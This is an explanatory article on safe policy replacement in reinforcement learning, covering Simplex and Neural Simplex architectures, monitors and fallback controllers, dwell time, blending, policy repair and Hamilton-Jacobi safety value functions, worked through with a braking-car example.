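# Safe policy replacement in reinforcement learning: switching from a learned policy to a safer one at run time

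## What it means to replace a policy while it runs

Safe policy replacement is a way to run a machine on a learned controller that might fail. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Such controllers can drive cars and fly drones well, but engineers can seldom prove that they will never cause a crash. Policy replacement leaves the learned controller in charge most of the time, but checks each action before the machine carries it out. If an action fails the check, a more cautious controller acts instead. This backup controller can be very simple, such as emergency braking for a car or hovering in place for a drone.

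### States, actions, rewards and failures

A *state* is a set of variables sufficient to predict how the machine and its surroundings will behave, given what the controller does next. At each time step, the controller observes the state and picks an *action*. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a number, the *reward*. A *policy*, usually written π, maps states to actions. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count anything from a lookup table to an explicit search as a policy. A policy may be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action.

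Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a second interpretation of the same formula, in which the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step, with no reward after that. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. A state with a small immediate reward can still have a high value if it tends to lead to states with large rewards.

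Together, these pieces make a *Markov decision process*: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the machine reached that state.

This model does not forbid crashes, though a designer can attach a penalty to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that with a 100-point penalty for a collision, a learned policy may still choose to collide if the expected reward elsewhere outweighs it. With that penalty, a shortcut with a 1% chance of collision loses one point on average, so a policy trained to maximize return will take it if the time saved earns two points.

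Researchers usually represent failures that nobody would trade against reward as a *failure set*, the set of states that the machine must never enter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines this set as F = {s : g(s) < 0}, where g is a safety margin such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The paper's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay out of F at every time step with probability 1. This constraint is separate from the reward, so no amount of reward can make entering F acceptable.

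### A car and a wall

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s². Its controller picks an acceleration every 0.5 s and holds it until the next decision. The goal is to stop 0.5 m from the wall.

The state consists of the car's distance d to the wall and its speed v. The failure set contains the states with d below zero, so a car that stops exactly at the wall avoids failure. At full braking, the car needs v²/(2 × 5), or v²/10, metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 2.5 m at 5 m/s.

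If the car is 8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, it has not hit anything and g is well above zero, but no policy can prevent the crash. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make the same point in *The Safety Filter* with a drone that is already unsafe before it collides, because it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. To stay out of the failure set, the system must therefore stay inside a smaller region, the *recoverable set*, from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. For the car, this is the set of states with d ≥ v²/10.

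The car is an unusually easy example. Nothing stops it sooner than full braking, so full braking can rescue it from every state that the best possible policy could. On a more complicated machine, the available cautious policy may work from fewer states than the best possible one. The stopping formula is also exact here because the example assumes a dry road and no error in the measured distance.

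### Task policy, fallback policy and monitor

Every replacement scheme has three parts. The *task policy* is the policy that normally acts, and it has been trained to earn reward. The *fallback policy* is the safer one that acts when the scheme overrules the task policy. It is also called the backup, recovery, baseline or safe policy. The *monitor* is the rule that determines which of the two acts at each step. The moment control passes from one policy to the other is the *handover*. The monitor and fallback policy together form a *safety filter*, which either lets a proposed action through or changes it.

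Hsu and colleagues list the intervention scheme, the way in which a filter changes an action, as a separate part. In policy replacement the scheme is a plain switch. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write this switch as a rule with two branches:

- if Δ(s, a) > Δmin, execute the action a that the task policy proposes in state s;
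- otherwise, execute the fallback policy's action for s.

Here Δ is a safety score for the state, or for the state and proposed action together, and Δmin is a threshold. Much of the research on replacement concerns how to obtain Δ.

Engineers use the same three parts today in what they call the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this architecture as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the capability, but it has authority over the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. The fallback can be less skilled than the learned controller, but it must be simple enough for engineers to verify and must keep the machine safe over a stated range of conditions.

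The car's fallback policy is full braking. The car starts 29 m from the wall with a bad task policy that holds 10 m/s. The monitor computes how far from the wall the proposed action would leave the car half a second later, and compares that distance with the distance the car would then need to stop.

| Time | Distance to wall | Distance after 0.5 s more at 10 m/s | Distance needed to stop | Policy that acts |
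| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | 29 m | 24 m | 10 m | task |
| 0.5 s | 24 m | 19 m | 10 m | task |
| 1.0 s | 19 m | 14 m | 10 m | task |
| 1.5 s | 14 m | 9 m | 10 m | fallback |

The handover happens 14 m from the wall, when the car could still stop with 4 m to spare. The controller cannot act again for half a second. If the task policy continued until then, the car would be 9 m from the wall and would hit it at about 3 m/s even under full braking. A monitor that checked only the current state would let the task policy continue, because the stopping distance is 10 m and the car has 14 m left.

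### Action replacement

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), gives the standard definition of *action replacement*. It uses a safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if a verification method has shown action a to be safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. The machine executes the proposed action if φ(s, a) = 1, and otherwise executes a substitute ψ(s) that is itself verified as safe.

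Krasowski and colleagues find two kinds of substitute action in the literature. A *sampled safe action* is drawn uniformly at random from all the actions that pass verification in the current state. A *failsafe action* comes from a separate controller built for the purpose, or from a human. At 14 m from the wall, any braking between about 0.91 and 5 m/s² keeps the car recoverable for another step. Sampling picks a random value from that range, whereas the failsafe controller brakes at 5 m/s².

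Sampling requires the filter to compute the whole set of safe actions while the machine is moving. When there is too little time for that, according to the survey, the failsafe action is the only feasible option. The failsafe action is also the one that fits the idea of a second policy, because full braking is a complete plan for bringing the car to rest, while a random safe action determines only what the car does for the next half second.

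Action replacement had the most publications of the methods in the survey, and it did well in the survey's own tests. These covered two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that flies in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. On the drone task, replacement with sampled actions earned more reward on average than masking and projection, the two other ways of changing actions, and intervened less often. Both tasks are small, so the ranking may not hold for larger machines.

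### Constrained training, masking, projection and retraining

Several other methods aim at the same goal and are easy to confuse with replacement.

Constrained training uses a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the model, for example 1 per crash. The policy is trained to get the highest return while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the main algorithms of this family and notes that all of them constrain an expectation. A car that hits the wall on one run in a hundred therefore meets a limit of 0.01, which is why Oh and colleagues reject the framework for machines where even one failure is unacceptable.

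*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so at 14 m the car's policy could choose only from the range 0.91 to 5 m/s². *Projection* lets the policy choose freely and then moves its choice to the nearest safe action, here 0.91 m/s², after which only full braking will keep the car safe. Neither method hands control to a second policy, although Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter can be viewed as relying on a fallback, since an action is safe only if it is possible to continue safely after it.

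Retraining changes the task policy between runs, so it helps the next run but not the one that is going wrong. Replacement changes what the machine does during the current run and leaves the policy's parameters alone. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) ran the same learned driving policy with and without a run-time filter on four simulated road tasks. The filter lowered the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 without any retraining.

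The methods can also be used together. A policy trained under a cost limit will propose fewer unsafe actions, and a filter can block the rest.

### Three questions about any handover

In the table, the switch should happen at 14 m, and a monitor that braked at 19 m would have overruled a safe action. Engineers call a monitor *permissive* if it rarely does this. Permissiveness matters because each needless handover takes control away from the policy that is good at the task. For the car, one line of algebra finds the last safe moment to switch. No such formula exists for a walking robot, so the monitor has to rely on a *safety value function*, which rates how safe the future is from a given state under a given policy. The rating depends on the policy because a state may be safe if the fallback takes over now but hopeless if the task policy continues.

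Whether the constraint holds depends partly on the kind of guarantee and partly on the accuracy of the monitor. Hsu and colleagues distinguish a robust guarantee, under which the machine avoids failure for every disturbance within stated bounds, from a probabilistic one, under which it avoids failure with at least a stated probability. They consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car on a public road. The monitor's accuracy matters because a small error can let an unsafe action through. In the 14 m case, the action would have left the car 9 m to stop in when it needed 10 m. If a learned monitor had estimated the stopping distance at 8.9 m, the safety filter would have allowed the action and the car would have crashed.

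A safe replacement policy can still leave the task undone, as when a robot avoids collisions by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. In the braking-car example, if full braking keeps control from 14 m until the car is at rest, the car stops 4 m from the wall, 3.5 m short of its goal. Steady braking at about 3.7 m/s² from the same point would have stopped it at the goal just as safely. Whether the car ever covers the remaining 3.5 m depends on when the task policy regains control and what actions it then proposes.

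## How long the fallback keeps control

In the braking-car example, the fallback takes over 14 m from the wall. It can replace the task policy for a single action, until the machine has recovered, or permanently.

Suppose the car's task policy always tries to reach and hold 10 m/s, and the engine can accelerate the car by up to 5 m/s². If the fallback keeps control for good, the car brakes to rest 4 m from the wall and stays there. If the fallback replaces only one action at a time, the monitor tests a new proposal from the task policy every half second, and the run continues like this:

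| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Policy that acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 s | 14 m | 10 m/s | fallback |
| 2.0 s | 9.6 m | 7.5 m/s | fallback |
| 2.5 s | 6.5 m | 5 m/s | fallback |
| 3.0 s | 4.6 m | 2.5 m/s | task |
| 3.5 s | 2.75 m | 5 m/s | fallback |
| 4.0 s | 0.9 m | 2.5 m/s | fallback |
| 4.5 s | 0.25 m | 0 m/s | fallback |

At 3.0 s the car is slow enough for the monitor to allow another burst of acceleration, so it speeds up towards the wall and then brakes hard again. It stops 0.25 m from the wall, overshooting its goal of 0.5 m. An intermediate rule would let the fallback bring the car to rest each time before returning control to the learned policy. Starting 4 m from the wall, the car would then move forward in three stages of 1.25 m and stop at the same distance from the wall. All three rules keep the car from hitting the wall, but its motion differs greatly between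 them.

### Simplex: replacement until someone intervenes

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade the software of factories and defence systems while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never installed a successful process improvement, because the last change to its control code had halted production. The usual protection against faults, a majority vote among several copies of a program, does not make upgrades safe. An upgrade to a minority of the copies has no effect because the old copies outvote the new ones, while an upgrade to the majority lets a bug in the new version determine the output.

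Simplex instead keeps the old controller alongside the new one. Their outputs may differ, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. The 1995 report compares the old controller to an airliner's oxygen mask, which does not work as well as a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

The best-known version of the idea is in Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw argues in a 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, that the idea applies well beyond control systems, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

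*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one that they cannot verify. They can still use the fast one if they prevent it from changing the items in the list, check that its output is in order, and set a time limit. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

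A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The decision logic therefore uses the same kind of test as the car's monitor, and lets a command through if the verified controller could still stabilise the machine afterwards. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the much older 747. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

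This guarantee also depends on how engineers build the computer system. According to Sha, they must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works under all the faults they have assumed. A neural network that freezes a shared processor could keep the fallback from taking over, even if the monitor is perfect.

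The original design had no rule for giving control back. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues write that an unrecoverable command disabled the new controller until somebody re-enabled it by hand. That is reasonable for a software upgrade, since engineers want to find the bug before they try again. It suits a learned policy less well, because the policy may propose one bad action in an unusual state and then handle the next thousand states better than the fallback would.

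### Neural Simplex: return and retraining

Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex Architecture to return control to the task policy automatically, and to improve that policy while the fallback is in control. As in the braking-car example, the monitor checks one step ahead and overrules any action that would take the machine out of the fallback's recoverable set. The task policy regains control only when a separate, stricter test is met.

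The return test has two proposed versions. One simulates the task policy for the next T steps and returns control only if the monitor would accept every action. The other measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state in which the monitor would overrule the task policy, and returns control once that distance exceeds a margin ε. A poor choice of T or ε does not endanger the machine, because the monitor keeps checking every action after the return. The exact values also made little difference to the system's behaviour in the reported experiments.

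One of their case studies is a simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 m/s past 12 round obstacles to a target. At full speed, the monitor hands control to the fallback if the next action would bring the rover less than 0.41 m from an obstacle. The learned policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which ensures that the monitor will not intervene during the next four steps of 0.1 s. The gap between the two distances stops the rover from switching back and forth between policies at a single boundary.

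The return test also affects the design of the fallback. A rover that only braked, and stopped half a metre from an obstacle, would never meet the 0.81 m condition. The rover's fallback therefore brakes, picks a random safe heading, turns, and drives that way until it has enough room.

While the fallback is in control, the task policy continues to run in "shadow mode". At every step it proposes an action, and a simulator computes what that action would have led to. An unrecoverable action receives a reward of −20,000, and an action that reaches the target receives 10,000. All other actions receive a penalty that grows with the distance to the target. The task policy is never trained on the fallback's actions, because imitating them could make it perform worse.

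The rover was run from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and was in control for 70,974 steps in total. The task policy was updated once at each of these steps. It was then tested without a filter from 1,000 starting points, at four stages of this retraining.

| Updates | Runs ended by an unrecoverable action | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
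| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. The authors attribute the advantage of online retraining to its focus on the states the system actually visits. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table does not show how much of the gain would carry over to a new course. Even on the familiar course, the retrained policy proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 of the 1,000 runs, so it still needs the fallback.

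The other main case study is a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback switches the pump off, since no action can take back insulin that the patient has already received. Control returns to the task policy if the monitor would accept its actions over a horizon of 10. Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early to get a poor policy. It caused handovers in 250 of the first 400 runs, but with retraining, none of the remaining 9,600 runs had one. In a separate test on 1,000 starting states, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained policy never did. Part of that difference is due to how poor the original policy was.

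### Chattering and dwell time

*Chattering* is rapid switching between the two policies. It tends to happen when control returns to the task policy too early, while the state is only just inside the recoverable set. The task policy is then likely to repeat the kind of action that caused the handover. Chattering wears out motors and brakes and can make a machine unstable.

A controller is *stable* if it brings the machine back to its target state after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can still be unstable. *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* (Kloos and Majumdar, 2013) gives a small example in which the state is a point in a plane and the target is the origin. The old controller moves the point around the origin in a shrinking circle, and the new one moves it in a shrinking ellipse that is twice as wide as it is high. With either controller alone, the path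 shrinks by about 6% per turn.

Now suppose the controllers swap every quarter-turn:

1. The point starts 1 unit above the origin, and the new controller carries it along the ellipse to 1.97 units on the right.
2. The old controller carries it along a circle to 1.94 units below the origin.
3. The new controller carries it along a larger ellipse to 3.8 units on the left.
4. The old controller brings it back to the top, now 3.76 units above the origin.

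Each turn nearly quadruples the distance. The system in the paper's simulation also failed to settle, even though its switching pattern was less extreme: a safety rule forced a switch to the old controller only when the point was about to cross one half of the horizontal axis.

The standard way to prevent overly frequent switching is a *dwell time*, a minimum time that a controller must stay in control before the next switch. An *average dwell time* τ is more flexible, allowing at most N₀ + L/τ switches in any period of length L, where the constant N₀ leaves room for some switches in quick succession.

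Kloos and Majumdar use a known theorem to find a sufficient τ. Each controller has an energy function, which measures how far the machine is from its target and falls at a rate of at least λ while that controller acts. The two controllers measure energy differently, so a switch can make the measured energy jump by up to a factor μ. The system is stable if

τ > ln(μ)/λ

In the example, μ is 2, so each switch can at most double the energy. With λ at 0.02, the energy takes about 34.7 time units to halve, so τ must exceed that to offset the doubling.

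With immediate returns, the new controller was in charge 75.4% of the time, but the system was unstable. The dwell-time rule made the system stable but cut the new controller's share to 6.3%. No switching strategy with the same average dwell time could have done much better, since this one reached about 80% of the theoretical maximum. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the system might also be stable with a shorter wait.

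A robot experiment shows a similar cost. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a controller for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. The task policy comes from reinforcement learning, and the fallback is a simple path-following algorithm with a top speed of 0.5 m/s. Under their rule, the task policy may act only if

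- its next action keeps the robot in the region from which the fallback can recover, and
- at least T seconds have passed since the fallback took over.

To choose T, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. They set T to 12.45 s, the longest time the fallback needed to settle on the path from any state inside the switching boundary.

In simulation, on a track with right-angled corners and straight sides of 7.5 to 10 m, the task policy alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. The combined controller strayed at most 0.708 m, but it averaged only 0.492 m/s, close to the 0.490 m/s of the fallback alone. It was this slow because of the 12.45 s dwell time. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m in that time, so a single handover at a corner leaves the fallback in control for most of the next side. On a smoothly curved track, where the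 monitor did not need to intervene, the filter barely reduced the speed, from 0.544 m/s to 0.543 m/s.

Jäger and colleagues also tested a task policy that they had stopped training early. On its own, it strayed 2.75 m from the path. With the fallback available, the largest deviation was 0.936 m, within the limit but well above the worst case of 0.681 m in their simulations. They attribute the difference to sharp corners that the random paths had not covered. The dwell time comes from the same simulations, so it could also be too short for such corners.

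### Choosing the switching rule by optimisation

The dwell times above come from a worst-case calculation. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) optimise the switching rule in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They focus on delayed observations. A driving policy trained only on prompt observations may act badly when one arrives late, because the traffic has since moved.

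The switch can be modeled as a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that run in real time. If an observation arrives before the clock reaches a limit t, the task policy chooses the action. If the clock reaches t first, control passes to the fallback, which acts as soon as the observation arrives. After each fallback action, the automaton tests an exit condition, such as one about the road, and either ends the fallback's control or calls it again. The designer can add a counter that requires at least k fallback actions in a row, in effect a dwell time measured in actions.

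Su and colleagues then convert the automaton into a Markov decision process whose actions are design choices, such as the value of t and which of several fallbacks to use. The transition probabilities come from an assumed distribution of delays or from simulation. An algorithm searches for choices that satisfy hard limits, such as a maximum probability of some unwanted event, and come as close as possible to softer targets, such as using little computation. The best solution may choose randomly among several settings. The choices satisfy the limits under the model's probabilities, but they may violate them on a real road if long delays are more common than the designer assumed.

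### Blending instead of switching

Chattering requires a sharp boundary between two policies. In the method that Cao and colleagues published in June 2026, called AutoSafe, the boundary becomes a gradual transition. The machine executes a weighted average of the two proposed actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) × task action + λ × fallback action

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 in a clearly safe state and 0 at the edge of the safe region:

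λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

This λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the decay rate in the dwell-time theorem. The number p sets how suddenly the fallback comes in. Halfway to the edge, at m = 0.5, the fallback contributes 38% of the action if p = 1 but only 8% if p = 5. A small neural network learns p together with the task policy. The blend also reduces the random variation that the learning policy adds to its actions, so the machine explores less as it gets closer to danger.

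If the monitor detects an imminent violation, it makes a hard switch as a last resort, setting λ to 1 so that the fallback acts alone. AutoSafe's safety guarantee depends on this switch, but blending makes the switch less likely to be needed.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a hard-switching Simplex filter on four simulated tasks, using five random seeds for each. The difference was largest for a quadrotor that had to fly to a goal. AutoSafe earned an average return of 740.8 with no safety violations, whereas hard switching earned 17.5 with an average of 50 violations. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, neither method had any violations, and AutoSafe earned 477.7 while hard switching earned 384.5. Hard switching did slightly better at regulating blood glucose, earning −124.0 to AutoSafe's −131.2. On a four-legged robot, AutoSafe's average was higher, but the results varied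 so much between seeds that the difference means little. The policies in these tests learned while the filter was active, so the results do not show how much blending would help a policy that is already trained.

Averaging two actions can also produce an unsafe one. If the task policy would pass a tree on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average steers into the tree. The fallback in the experiments suits blending well because it is a simple feedback law that pulls the machine back towards the middle of an oval safe region. On a road with obstacles, safety would depend much more on the hard switch happening in time.

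### Repairing the task policy

All these rules manage a task policy that continues to make the same mistakes, unless someone retrains it. Frequent intervention also takes computing time. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, study a safety controller that looks T steps ahead. It first simulates the task policy over that period. If the simulation predicts an unsafe state, the controller searches for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … that satisfies three conditions:

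- each state follows from the last according to the model, x₍t+1₎ = f(xₜ, uₜ);
- every state from step 1 to step T is safe, φ(xₜ) ≤ 0;
- the first action is the one that the task policy proposed.

If such a sequence exists, the controller allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it drops the third condition and searches again for a substitute. In the worst case, one decision therefore requires evaluating the task policy T times and solving two optimisation problems.

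*Policy repair* means changing the task policy's parameters so that the safety controller overrides it as rarely as possible. The simple way is to run the two together, record each state and the action executed, and train the task policy to copy those actions. These steps repeat until the safety controller no longer intervenes or a maximum number of rounds is reached.

Copying the interventions can make the task policy safer but worse at its job, because the safety controller is not good at the task. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the repair that deviates least from the original policy. They use an optimisation problem that handles the policy update and the safety constraints together. It generates the safe demonstrations that the original policy would have been most likely to produce, and the task policy then learns from them. The method needs access to the policy's parameters but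 not to its original training data. Unlike the retraining in Neural Simplex, it does not require anyone to design a reward, which Zhou and colleagues think is easy to get wrong. They report that the method was effective in their case studies, including a simulated driving task in which the safety controller had only an approximate model of the vehicle.

A repaired policy that no longer triggers the safety controller is probably safer, but the evidence is statistical. If 300 independent runs pass without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 1% of runs at the usual 95% confidence level, which is a good reason to leave the filter in place after the repair.

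### Certifying a region of parameters

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) aim to adapt a policy that is safe on one task to another task without losing its safety on the first or needing a filter afterwards. A filter could block unsafe actions after the update, but they point out that it might also hide that the policy has forgotten how to behave safely.

The method requires a function that labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A policy counts as safe if it prefers a safe action in every state where at least one action is unsafe.

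It first finds a box around the current parameters in which every policy is safe. To check a box, it uses *interval bound propagation*, which passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, their product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for the score of each action. If a safe action's lowest possible score in a given state is higher than every unsafe action's highest possible score, every policy in the box chooses a safe action in that state.

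Ordinary reinforcement learning then adapts the policy to the new task. After each update, the method moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge. This keeps the policy within the certified region, so its safety on the original task needs no further testing.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on two small grid worlds, one a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Their method preserved safety on the original task, whereas a common technique that only penalises large parameter changes could lose it. The certificate is deterministic, but the method has to list the safety-critical states, so the state space must be finite or divided into a finite number of cells. The ranges also become looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the box and leaves less room to learn.

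The guarantee covers only the original task. An action that was safe there may be dangerous in a new task with different dynamics. The label also covers only one step. For the car that is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, no action causes a crash within half a second, so every action would count as safe even though a crash is certain. Engineers could avoid this by counting every unrecoverable state as unsafe, but they would then have to compute the recoverable set, as they would for a run-time monitor. The problem is much smaller for an agent on a grid, which has no momentum.

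### Safe policy improvement

Some research uses "safe" for a different guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) considers an organisation that has a working policy and a fixed set of data collected in past operation. The organisation wants a better policy but cannot test one before deployment. An algorithm may overestimate the value of an action that appears only a few times in the data.

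Their method counts how often each combination of state and action occurs. The new policy may depart from the old one only where this count reaches a chosen minimum; otherwise it keeps the old policy's probability for that action. With high probability, the new policy's expected return is then at most a stated amount below the old policy's. A higher minimum count reduces the uncertainty behind that amount.

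This guarantee applies to return and does not limit failures. The shortcut from the previous section saves time worth two points but carries a 1% chance of a collision, which has a 100-point penalty. If the old policy used the shortcut only occasionally, but often enough to provide good data, the new policy may use it on every trip. Its expected return would rise by one point on each trip that used to go the long way, so the guarantee would hold even though the car would crash more often.

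## What a safety value function measures

Every monitor compares a number with a threshold. For the braking car, the number was the distance left after full braking. Other monitors use the chance of a crash or the average damage, and which of two states is more dangerous can depend on the measure used. In their review of safety filters, Hsu and colleagues start from the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have, and the other measures are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

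### The worst margin ever reached

For the car, the safety margin g(s) is the distance to the wall in metres, and a negative value means failure. The *worst margin* V(s) is the smallest value that g will take from now on if the machine follows the best possible policy:

V(s) = max over policies of the min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ)

V has the same unit as g. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 are exactly those from which some policy can avoid failure forever, so they form the largest recoverable set.

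The car's best policy is full braking, and it is closest to the wall when it stops, so V = d − v²/10. At 10 m/s, V is 4 m when the car is 14 m from the wall and −2 m when it is 8 m away. The negative value means that the car would stop 2 m beyond the wall if the wall were not solid.

This way of measuring safety goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs showed how to turn a yes-or-no contest, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, into a contest over a quantity, such as how close the pursuer gets. The best strategy for the quantity is also a best strategy for the yes-or-no contest. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, the branch of control theory that grew out of this work, measures how close a system will come to crashing rather than whether it will crash.

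V satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows s after action a. The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on. For the car at 14 m, full braking leads to 9.6 m at 7.5 m/s, where V is 4 m, so the equation gives min{14, 4} = 4. Holding the speed leads to 9 m at 10 m/s, where V is −1 m. The monitor overrules that action because it leads to a state with negative V.

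Wind, a slippery road or another driver may also affect the next state. Engineers can plan for the worst by adding a disturbance w, which may take any value within stated bounds:

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ min over w of V(s′) }

The equation assumes the worst possible disturbance for each action the machine takes. If the car's brakes can deliver anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s², and the margin becomes d − v²/8. At d = 14 m and v = 10 m/s, the margin is 1.5 m, compared with 4 m if the brakes always deliver 5 m/s².

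### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The standard way to compute V is to lay a grid over the states and work backwards in time. Each grid point holds one number, initially g, which is the correct value for a run that ends immediately. Each sweep then applies the Bellman equation at every point. After k sweeps, each number is the worst margin over the next k steps. According to Hsu and colleagues, the numbers usually stop changing after finitely many sweeps.

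The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 points per variable, the car's grid stores 2,500 numbers, one for each combination of distance and speed. A grid for six variables stores 15.6 billion numbers, which take up 62.5 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a seventh variable raises this to 3.1 terabytes. A drone has twelve variables if its model includes position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate in three dimensions. Its grid would take up about a billion terabytes, and every sweep would have to try many actions at every point.

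Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six continuous state variables, while *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts it at about five. A coarser grid saves memory but loses the accuracy that a monitor needs. Fifty points over 100 m are 2 m apart, but a difference of one metre was enough to make the braking car crash.

If a system's variables form two groups of three that do not affect each other, two grids of 125,000 points can replace one of 15.6 billion. Most robots cannot be split this way, so researchers have turned to learning V from experience. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues learned safe sets and safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. They also compared learned results with analytic and numerical solutions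 where those exist. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that learned versions have scaled to camera images, though they need many samples.

### Discounting the worst margin

The Bellman equation above is a poor basis for learning because it can have more than one solution. For a car parked 4 m from the wall, the best action is to stay still, so s′ = s and the equation becomes V = min{4, V}. The correct value, V = 4, solves it, but so do V = 0 and V = −100. The grid method avoids the wrong solutions because it starts from g and only lowers its values. A neural network starts from arbitrary values and can get stuck at a wrong solution.

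Fisac and colleagues make the equation learnable by adding a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Here too, γ acts as the probability that the run continues. If the run ends now, only the present margin counts, and if it continues, the original equation applies. For the parked car, V = 4 is now the only solution.

The new equation is a *contraction*. If two guesses for V differ by at most some amount, then after one update of both they differ by at most γ times that amount. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting point. If the first guess for the parked car is −100 and γ is 0.9, the error starts at 104 m, falls by 10% with each update, and is under 3 mm after 100 updates.

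An algorithm can now learn the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s from recorded steps, without a model of the machine. It moves Q(s, a) a little towards

(1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

whenever it observes a step from s to s′. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted equation of this kind for cars, because grids are too expensive. *λ-Reachability* (2026) builds on it for humanoid robots, with the signs reversed: there, a positive value means danger and a maximum takes the place of the minimum.

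Discounting makes V too high because the discounted equation mixes in the present margin, which can never be smaller than the worst margin. The table compares the values for two states of the braking car.

| State | True worst margin | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 m from the wall at 10 m/s | 4 m | 5.75 m | 4.19 m |
| 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s | −1 m | 0.75 m | −0.81 m |

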